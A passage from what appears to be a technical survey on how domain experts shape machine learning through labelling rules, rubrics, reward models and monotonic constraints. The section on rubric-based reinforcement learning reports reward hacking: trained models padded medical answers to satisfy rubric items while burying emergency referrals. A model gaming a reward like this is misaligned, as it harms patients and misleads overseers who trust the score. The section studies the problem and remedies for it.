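The gap and P-wave rules were hand-made features in the older method. Here they shape the training labels instead, and the finished network does not need them to make a prediction. The network can also be right about cases the rules don't cover. None of the team's 33 rules for chemicals and diseases applied to the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but a network trained on the rules' labels correctly identified a causal link in it. In another test, radiologists helped to teach an image network through written reports, without having to describe features of the images. They helped to write 18 rules that labeled X-rays based on the text of their reports, and the team used those labels to train a network on the images alone.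 Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on hand labels.

### How well do first-time users write rules?

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel at a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers. They invited 15 people, all of whom could program in Python, and one declined to write rules. The participants spent a seven-hour day on instruction and practice, including about two and a half hours of writing rules. For comparison, the team trained models on about 2,500 hand-made labels, the number that crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

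The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). On a scale of 0 to 100, the participants' models averaged 30.4 and the models trained on hand labels averaged 20.9. Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the models trained on hand labels.

This is good evidence that writing rules can be a more efficient use of time than labeling single examples, but weaker evidence about expertise. The task was to find married couples in news articles, which requires no biomedical knowledge, and the hand labels came from crowd workers. Writing good rules also seems to be a separate skill. The Snorkel team's own 11 rules for this task produced a model with an F1 of 54.2, the same as a model trained on the full set of hand labels. Pooling the participants' 125 rules also helped. When the team allowed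 for overlap between them, the rules' combined votes scored 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's rules.

### Language models as rule writers

Writing rules requires programming, which excludes many experts, so researchers have tried having language models write the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt, first presented in 2023, in which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced labelling functions for six text data sets. Its rules covered far more cases than human-written ones but were often less accurate. On film reviews, the average human rule labelled 24 per cent with 70 per cent accuracy, while the average Codex rule labelled 89 per cent with 60 per cent accuracy. One Codex rule marked any YouTube comment containing "like", "share" or "watch" as spam.

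Huang and colleagues then added human knowledge to the prompt, for example that spammers tend to talk about "my channel". The rules' average accuracy rose from 65 to 80 per cent on the YouTube comments and from 57 to 82 per cent on news topics. It also rose on film reviews but fell on the other three data sets, so an expert's hints do not reliably improve the rules the model writes.

Two more recent systems don't need the expert to write rules, but they still need people to supply correct labels, which the systems use to derive or check the rules. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) prompts a language model to derive keyword or pattern rules from correctly labelled sentences, with at most ten keywords or patterns per rule. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines keyword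 rules written by GPT-4.1 with small classifiers, and uses a seed set of correct labels, about 1.5 per cent of the data, to discard unreliable rules.

The results of Lam and colleagues suggest that this works best on everyday subjects. On YouTube comments, their final model had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a model trained only on the 18 seed labels. On ChemProt, where the task is to identify the relation between a chemical and a protein in a scientific abstract, their model scored 0.365, barely above the 0.355 from training on the 241 seed labels alone. Two earlier systems that relied on language models for their rules scored 0.18 and 0.23, well below the model trained on seed labels alone. ChemProt has ten categories, some of them very rare, and Lam and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortage of examples. The language models may also have lacked knowledge of chemistry.

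*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a person and a language model label text together. Users assemble rules from lists of phrases instead of writing code. Active learning picks out doubtful cases, and the language model suggests labels, further phrases and new rules. In a study with 36 participants, users of the tool labelled 370 restaurant reviews about as accurately as people working by hand, and clearly more accurately than people using Snorkel. One participant complained that with Snorkel, "I almost need to code a function for every instance". On 10,000 short texts, users of the tool reached 85 per cent accuracy much sooner than people using the alternatives.

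GPT-3.5 alone was also about as accurate as the new tool on the restaurant reviews. It is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about whether current models could replace the rules altogether. All the participants had a background in computer science, so it is unclear whether the tool would help a doctor without one.

### What an expert can supply in an hour

Data scientists interviewed by Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, said that experts were hard to get hold of. One was getting about an hour a week. The team built a tool called Ziva to make better use of such an hour. It groups similar texts, shows the expert one typical text from each group, and asks why its label is right. The study compared five ways of answering:

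| How the expert justifies a label | Average time per text | Data scientists' ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the words that justify it | 39 seconds | 12.5 |
| Highlight words and sort them under concepts such as "food is tasty" | 37 seconds | 22.5 |
| Mark separately the words for the topic ("cake") and the description ("moist") | 82 seconds | 30 |
| Shorten the text to what justifies the label | 107 seconds | 17.5 |
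| Edit the text until the label is no longer right | 107 seconds | 22.5 |

The times come from 12 volunteers without machine learning expertise who stood in for experts on restaurant reviews, with only three to five people per method. Sorting highlighted words under concepts seems worthwhile, since it took no longer than plain highlighting and the seven data scientists preferred the result. In a follow-up with 88 crowd workers, plain highlighting caused more stress than most of the other methods, although the workers who used it felt relatively successful.

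Park and colleagues then built simple rule models, each from ten reviews justified with one of the methods. The model based on plain highlighting found 89 per cent of the positive reviews in a test set but only 3 per cent of the negative ones. The other models were more balanced, which the team considers more promising at this stage, but none found more than a quarter of the positive reviews or an eighth of the negative ones. Ten examples were too few to show which kind of justification trains the best model.

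*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) traced human feedback from its collection through to a trained network. At the University of Florida, 136 participants with a median age of 20 spent up to 30 minutes checking descriptions of short video clips. Each person used one method throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, correcting the wrong words, or writing freely. Yes/no answers were the fastest. Free text scored highest for quality overall, partly because the scoring gave credit for extra details, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell below that of selecting or correcting words.

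The team used each kind of feedback to fine-tune two models that process video and text, and then tested whether the models could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones:

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

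Free text scored best, and yes/no answers did surprisingly well for how little effort they take. But the differences between methods are uncertain because the test set had only ten clips. The standard prompt included the reviewer's feedback along with the description, so the scores may partly measure how well a model can read the reviewer's verdict. Fatigue may matter less for an expert with an hour a week than it did for students checking up to 100 clips in one sitting, which would favour the more detailed methods.

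### Disagreement, shared blind spots and missing reasons

People who know a subject well still describe it differently. When the 12 volunteers in the Ziva study sorted restaurant reviews into topics, all had topics for food and service, but their overall agreement was only 58 per cent on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. They also disagreed about which words supported a label. In a review that called a red velvet cake "rich and moist", most chose those two words, but one participant thought "red velvet cake" could count, and another suggested the reviewer's "ohhhh".

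Snorkel can merge conflicting labels from different people by treating each person as a rule. Ratner and colleagues did this with 102 crowd workers who had graded tweets about the weather. A model trained on the merged labels was 65.6 per cent accurate, compared with 68.8 per cent for one trained on hand-labelled data. But the calculation assumes that every case has one true label and that disagreement is error. If two groups of doctors define a disease differently, it will tend to rate the larger group as more accurate, whichever definition is better.

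Duplicate rules cause a more extreme version of this problem. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten rules. Five always give the same label as each other and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99 per cent of the time. A calculation that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five duplicates are 100 per cent accurate, because they always agree, and that the five good rules are 50 per cent accurate, because they match the duplicates only half the time. Snorkel therefore detects correlated rules and corrects for them, which takes about 15 seconds for 100 rules.

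These corrections don't help with cases that every rule misses. Lam and colleagues found a Yelp complaint about a restaurant that had closed to the public but still displayed its opening hours. None of the rules from the two earlier language-model systems covered it. A typical rule looked for phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible", which the reviewer hadn't used. Lam and colleagues had added classifiers that use word statistics and meaning as well as fixed phrases, and these correctly classified the review as negative. An expert would probably also have found the gap by reading a sample of the cases that no rule covered.

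A correct label does not include the reason for it, so a network trained on correctly labelled traces can still learn to detect mains hum. Shahriari and colleagues note that yes/no answers similarly do not show which part of a description is wrong. They asked the language model Llama 3 to fill in the missing detail by turning each kind of feedback into a full sentence. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68 to 82 per cent with word-by-word corrections, but lowered it from 65 to 26 per cent with yes/no answers, because Llama 3 had to invent the details. The expert has to supply the reason, perhaps by marking the P wave or rejecting the hum in an explanation of the network's prediction. A practitioner can then use this feedback to build counterexamples.

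## Setting the objective: costs, preferences and rubrics

Labels supply the right answers, and the objective determines how much each wrong answer counts. Training optimizes the model for the objective whether or not it matches what the expert cares about, so a poorly chosen objective can waste good labels. Experts can influence the objective without writing formulas, most simply by supplying one number.

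### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a cardiologist judges that missing a case of fibrillation is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the model gives a trace a probability p of fibrillation, ignoring the trace has an expected cost of 9p, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

9p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.1

For other costs, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 0.1. If 100 traces each receive a probability of 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 ignores them all and misses about 20 cases, at a cost of 180. The 0.1 threshold flags them all and raises about 80 false alarms, at a cost of 80.

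This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 traces with a predicted probability of 0.2 show fibrillation. The practitioner can check this on traces kept out of training.

The practitioner could instead build the ratio into training by multiplying the loss on every true case of fibrillation by nine. With cross-entropy, the best output for a trace whose real probability is p is then 9p / (9p + 1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p is 0.1, so in theory the two methods flag the same traces. Moving the threshold is usually more convenient, because the outputs remain real probabilities and the cardiologist can change the ratio later without retraining. A clinic with nobody free to check alarms, for example, might want a lower ratio.

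### Predicting spending instead of illness

A well-chosen ratio doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. Health systems often use risk scores to select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that based these scores on predicted health spending. Sicker patients usually cost more, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, so health systems spent less on their care, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than their health justified.

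With spending as the target, Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected for extra help. The review *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that their share could have risen to 46.5 per cent without the bias. That figure estimates the effect of removing the disparity, so a model retrained on a better target might not reach it.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the algorithm predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients. An ordinary accuracy check would therefore have missed the problem. Lowering the threshold would have admitted more patients without changing how they were ranked. The remedy is to predict something closer to illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*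 notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later built a corrected version whose predictions were fairer and more accurate, but that their evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

Researchers call this problem label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A doctor can judge this without knowing any machine learning, and that judgment may matter more than anything else the doctor says about the model. The asthma error in the pneumonia data arose in a similar way, because the death records reflected the treatment as well as the illness.

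### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model that answers patients' questions has no column of correct answers to predict, because two good replies to a worried parent may not share a sentence. Practitioners often show people two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second network, called a reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

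probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, this gives 0.88. The loss is the cross-entropy on the choice the person actually made.

The scores then serve as the reward for training the language model by reinforcement learning. In one common recipe, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely and the others less likely.

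*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. A preference, like a plain label, also leaves out the expert's reason.

### Rubrics as a reward

A rubric lets the expert write the reasons down, as a list of weighted criteria for one question. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues combine the decisions as a weighted sum:

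reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall, such as misinformation, earned 0.9. In an alternative, holistic version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

They used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical and scientific questions. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, a benchmark that marks each answer against criteria specific to the question. The model trained with the holistic version of the reward did best, scoring up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than one trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written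 for each question.

Language models wrote most of these rubrics using reference answers. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared them with rubrics written by people. Training on the human rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 34.8 per cent, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written by a model with reference answers and 32.0 for rubrics written by a model without them. A good reference answer seems to contain much of what an expert would put in a rubric, and a language model can extract it.

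### Turning physicians' edits into principles

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) involved physicians more directly. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers, and had three physicians choose the better one. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2 per cent of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, taking account of the physicians' choice. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections, repeating this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round, and none needed more than three.

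The work took 111 physicians about 632 hours and cost $15,172.80, or roughly five minutes and two dollars per question. Lyu and colleagues considered this too expensive to extend to every kind of question. But they noticed that the physicians kept making the same sorts of edit, so they grouped similar rubric items and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 reusable principles. One principle covers serious questions that nobody can settle without an examination. The answer should include this limit, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

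GPT-5.1 labels each new question according to how urgent it is, whether it contains enough information, whether the person asking is a professional, and which of 21 tasks it involves. These labels retrieve about 23 principles on average, which a language model turns into a rubric for that question. The team wrote rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way, without asking physicians to check each one. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small Alibaba model, after training on each kind of rubric.

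| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 |
| Written from the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 |
| Written from the principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 |

Most of the gain on the hard questions came from the draft rubrics, before the physicians corrected them. The drafts already reflected some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 had access to the physicians' preferred answers. The corrections mattered more on the full benchmark, where they added about four points to the six from the drafts. Lyu and colleagues also say that physician supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but on a separate test of safety and ethics the model scored lower with the corrected rubrics (81.7) than with the drafts (85.3).

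A model can also use the principles without any training. When a question arrives, a tool finds the matching principles and writes a rubric from them, which the model uses to revise its draft answer. This improved scores on the hard HealthBench questions for every model the team tried, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds of revision. This approach also lets a physician who disagrees with a principle have it rewritten, and the new wording applies to the next question. Neither use of the principles did much for multi-step medical reasoning.

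### Can a language model write the rubric itself?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether language models can write rubrics as well as experts do, which would let practitioners leave the experts out. They used 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Several language models then picked the better answer in each pair, first with no rubric, then with one they had written themselves, and finally with the annotators' rubric.

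| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Switching to human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points for every model tested. More computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it used 32 of its own rubrics per question instead of 4. With only two human criteria per question, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent.

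The main difficulty was deciding what mattered. The best of five rubric-writing methods recovered 53.8 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria generated by each method matched none of the human ones. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed a rate of 3 per cent.

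These figures probably exaggerate the gap on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that are hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. This selection also explains how some judges did worse than chance. The figures also compare models with people in general more than with domain experts, since many of the questions need no specialist knowledge.

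These results differ from those of Gunjal and colleagues, perhaps because the models had different information. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics matched human ones only when the model had a reference answer to work from, whereas the judges in *RubricBench* had only the question. Language models seem better at turning an expert's answer into criteria than at working out what an expert would care about.

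Automatic methods for writing rubrics are improving. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write five draft rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. The system then adds criteria for flaws that the draft misses and removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting rankings of answers matched those from expert-written rubrics 9 per cent better than the best competing method's did. This result compares automatic methods with each other, so it does not show how far they still fall short of experts.

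### A model that scored higher and answered worse

A rubric full of sensible criteria can still teach a model the wrong behavior. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for an emergency referral and 2 points for each of ten minor items, such as advice to note when the pain began, for a total of 30. Answer A omits the referral but meets all ten minor items, so it scores 20/30, or 0.67. Answer B gives the referral and meets six minor items, so it scores 22/30, or 0.73, only 2 points more than the dangerous answer. If B had met four minor items instead of six, it would have scored 18/30, or 0.60, which is less than A.

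Now suppose that the referral and those six items earn points only if an answer meets all seven. Answer A keeps only the points for the four items outside the group, so its score falls to 8/30, or 0.27. Answer B stays at 0.73. The rule is strict, because an answer with the referral and only five of the six items would also lose all 22 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happens when a model trains on the ordinary weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model from Alibaba, on medical questions with 300 rounds of reinforcement learning, and repeated the training three times. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on the benchmark's criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote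 and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the person asking, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports coverage, and anyone who looked only at that number would have seen an improvement. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward's author wanted. It requires no intent to deceive, since training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward.

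After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

Before any training, the researchers could see that an answer could earn a higher reward by naming one more item, even if it left out its most important recommendation. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Both of these effects are within the noise, because paraphrasing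 an answer moved the reward by about 1 point.

The mathematics of the sum explains this. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. If pᵢ rises a little, the expected reward rises at the rate

wᵢ / (total weight)

which is the same however badly the rest of the answer fails. If criteria must hold together in a group of total weight W, and the model meets them independently of one another, the rate becomes

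(W / total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

For the chest-pain rubric, suppose the model gives the referral one time in ten and meets each of the six grouped items nine times in ten. When the items are summed, giving the referral more often raises the score five times as much as an equal improvement in a minor item. With grouping, it raises the score nine times as much. Minor items are still easier to add, but they raise the score less while the referral is missing.

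### Which changes helped?

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangerous causes and deciding where the patient should go. A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. To find out which of these changes mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on several versions of the reward:

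| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
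| Rewritten groups, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

An expert who saw the buried referrals would probably ask for more points for the referral or for shorter answers. Neither change helped much. Giving the referral more points and removing the points for formatting and duplicate items didn't restore appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely more appropriate. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

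Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Giving one overall mark did slightly better, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that holistic marking worked best. Partial credit worked about as well as the strict rule, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on groups being all-or-nothing. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

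The model trained with ProRubric still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up the groups' points, so extra material can still raise the score, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. However, the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the requirements in the rubrics, so it isn't an ideal to return to. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness similarly fell from 62.5 before training to 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

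One control did much better than any of the rewards. The researchers trained the same small model to imitate a published set of answers, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Using the rubric to choose among finished answers did little harm. But imitation lowered scores on other tests, by 5.7 points on a medical exam for the smaller model and by 12 points on a set of hard science questions for the larger one.

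The damage also varied by subject. On a separate set of general criteria for appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why. Word-for-word grouping helped in dialogue much as it did in medicine. In science, where criteria require derivations and not just mentions, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

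### Was the sum to blame, or the missing criteria?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and explained it differently. Judges preferred the trained model when they had a rubric and the original when they didn't. Training mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. They argue that the rubrics left out important ways an answer can go wrong. If no criterion penalises padding or false claims, a longer answer has more chances to earn points and little risk of losing them.

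Some results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support them. In one version, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, which required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with word-for-word grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. The grouping experiments show that the sum causes part of the damage even when the criteria stay the same, but they don't show that the rubrics were complete. Both explanations are probably right, and an expert can act on both by telling the practitioner which items are essential to an answer and what would spoil it.

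The added criterion was also rather crude. It asks for nearly the same things as the clinicians' criteria, so the improvement comes partly from training for the test. The training judge also applied it mainly as a penalty on additions. On this criterion, the judge failed 54 per cent of the untrained model's answers, 82 per cent after the researchers inserted extra rubric terms, and only 57 per cent when they deleted the key sentence instead.

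### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a well-designed rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both judges against a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria on which an answer had newly earned credit and calculated the share for which the whole panel rejected that credit. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

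Both judges mistakenly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or addressed the right topic without making the right claim. An expert can make the first kind of mistake less likely by asking for one thing per criterion.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges by taking 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and removing everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases it had first accepted, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 per cent. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, because check-up schedules differ between regions. The model only remarked that they differ, and the judge accepted this. The paper proposes having the judge score whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether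 evidence supports it, then using the lowest of the three scores.

Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair defects in the rubric before training.

Judges' errors also limit what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can establish. Clinicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether answers met them. The researchers checked its decisions against more than 60,000 physician judgements. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The model was weakest on complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, but appropriateness changed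 by less than two points when another model wrote them.

The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna compared answers without any rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, one in about 66 per cent of the pairs it could decide and the other in about 94 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80 per cent of decided pairs.

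## Constraints on what the model may learn

An expert sometimes knows a rule that every prediction should follow, including those about unlabelled cases. A pharmacologist may know that the risk of a side effect does not fall as the dose rises, and a physicist knows that a sealed tank neither gains nor loses water. Practitioners can turn such knowledge into constraints. *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (Borghesi, Baldo and Milano, 2020) distinguishes hard constraints, which the model must satisfy, from soft ones, which carry a penalty when the model breaks them.

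### A soft constraint is a price

A soft constraint adds a term to the training loss:

L′ = L + λR

Here L is the ordinary loss, R measures how badly the model breaks the rule, and λ is the weight given to R. Suppose two patients differ only in their dose, and the model predicts a risk of 0.40 at the lower dose and 0.34 at the higher. R can be the size of the drop, 0.06, so the penalty is 0.06λ. Suppose breaking the rule also lowers L by 0.08. If λ is 1, breaking the rule lowers the total loss by 0.02, so the trained model will break it. If λ is 2, the penalty is 0.12 and breaking the rule would raise the total loss by 0.04, so the trained model will follow it. The penalty equals the reduction in L when λ is 0.08 / 0.06, or about 1.33.

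Many penalties square the violation, and then training usually leaves a little of it behind, because the square of a tiny number costs almost nothing. If the fit improves in proportion to the drop, a drop of size v changes the total loss by

−1.33v + λv²

which is lowest when v = 1.33 / (2λ). With λ at 20, a drop of about 0.033 remains, and with λ at 200 it is about 0.003.

The practitioner has to choose λ, and Borghesi and his co-authors warn that the choice is not trivial and can affect the outcome. *DIM* (2025) describes a typical procedure of sorting the predictions by the relevant feature, adding up the violations, combining them with the squared error and tuning λ. A pharmacologist can't be expected to have a view on λ, but can say whether occasional violations are tolerable.

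Penalties usually apply only to the training examples, so the model may break the rule on cases unlike them (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). If no patient in the data took more than 80 milligrams, the penalty has no effect on what the model predicts at 120 milligrams.

### Networks that cannot break the rule

A hard constraint can remove this gap. The simplest one allows only weights of zero or more and uses a curved function h that never falls as its input rises. For the two patients compared earlier, the higher dose can then only raise the input to each unit in the first layer or leave it unchanged. Since h never falls, each unit's output is at least as high as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Raising the dose therefore can't lower the predicted risk for any patient, whatever the starting dose. *Conformal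 Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this argument as a short proof by induction.

Training can adjust an unrestricted number w while the network uses w² as the weight, which keeps the weight from being negative without any checks during training. For example, a parameter of −0.3 acts as a weight of 0.09. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses this method to predict the probability that an event, such as death, has happened to a patient by a given time. The method ensures that the predicted probability never falls as time passes, which is true of the real probability by definition.

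The simple recipe usually constrains too much, since it makes the prediction rise with every input. Blood pressure is dangerous when it is too low as well as when it is too high, and a rule about dose should leave it alone. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this by limiting how steep the network can be and adding one extra connection. In the dose example, this gives

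score = g(all inputs) + k × dose

If g can fall by at most k for each extra unit of dose, the sum can't fall as the dose rises. The other inputs can still raise or lower the score.

A hard constraint can also add an unintended assumption. Most modern networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sartor and colleagues explain that ReLU combined with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, meaning curves that never bend downwards. The predicted risk could climb ever more steeply with dose, but it could never rise and then level off, as many real drug effects do. An expert who had asked only that risk should not fall would probably not notice this without seeing the curve.

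Older monotonic networks avoided the problem by using activation functions that flatten at both ends, but such networks are harder to train and can't follow a trend beyond a fixed range. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers are enough to match any rising pattern at any finite set of points, if the layers alternate between functions that flatten on the left and functions that flatten on the right. A four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero or negative also works, because each layer reverses the direction of the effect and an even number of reversals cancels out.

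On five public data sets, their network matched or beat the other monotonic methods. For heart disease, it was 94 per cent accurate, and the others ranged from 75 to 90. Every method compared was monotonic, though, so these results don't show whether the rule itself reduces accuracy.

Another approach is to train a mostly ordinary network and then check it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gradually raises the penalty until a verification program confirms that the rule holds over the whole range of inputs. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search for pairs of inputs that break the rule and feed them back into training. They separately enforce the rule when the network makes a prediction. They report that this can improve a model compared with training it without the rule. The drawback is the amount of computation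 required, which Sartor and colleagues say can be prohibitive for verification.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that companies already use one family of monotonic models, built from interpolated look-up tables, in production ranking systems. It also notes that the academic methods all take a fixed list of inputs. A patient's dose may change from day to day, and the rule "risk must not fall as dose rises" does not specify how long yesterday's dose should count.

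### Nine rules for a prostate cancer model

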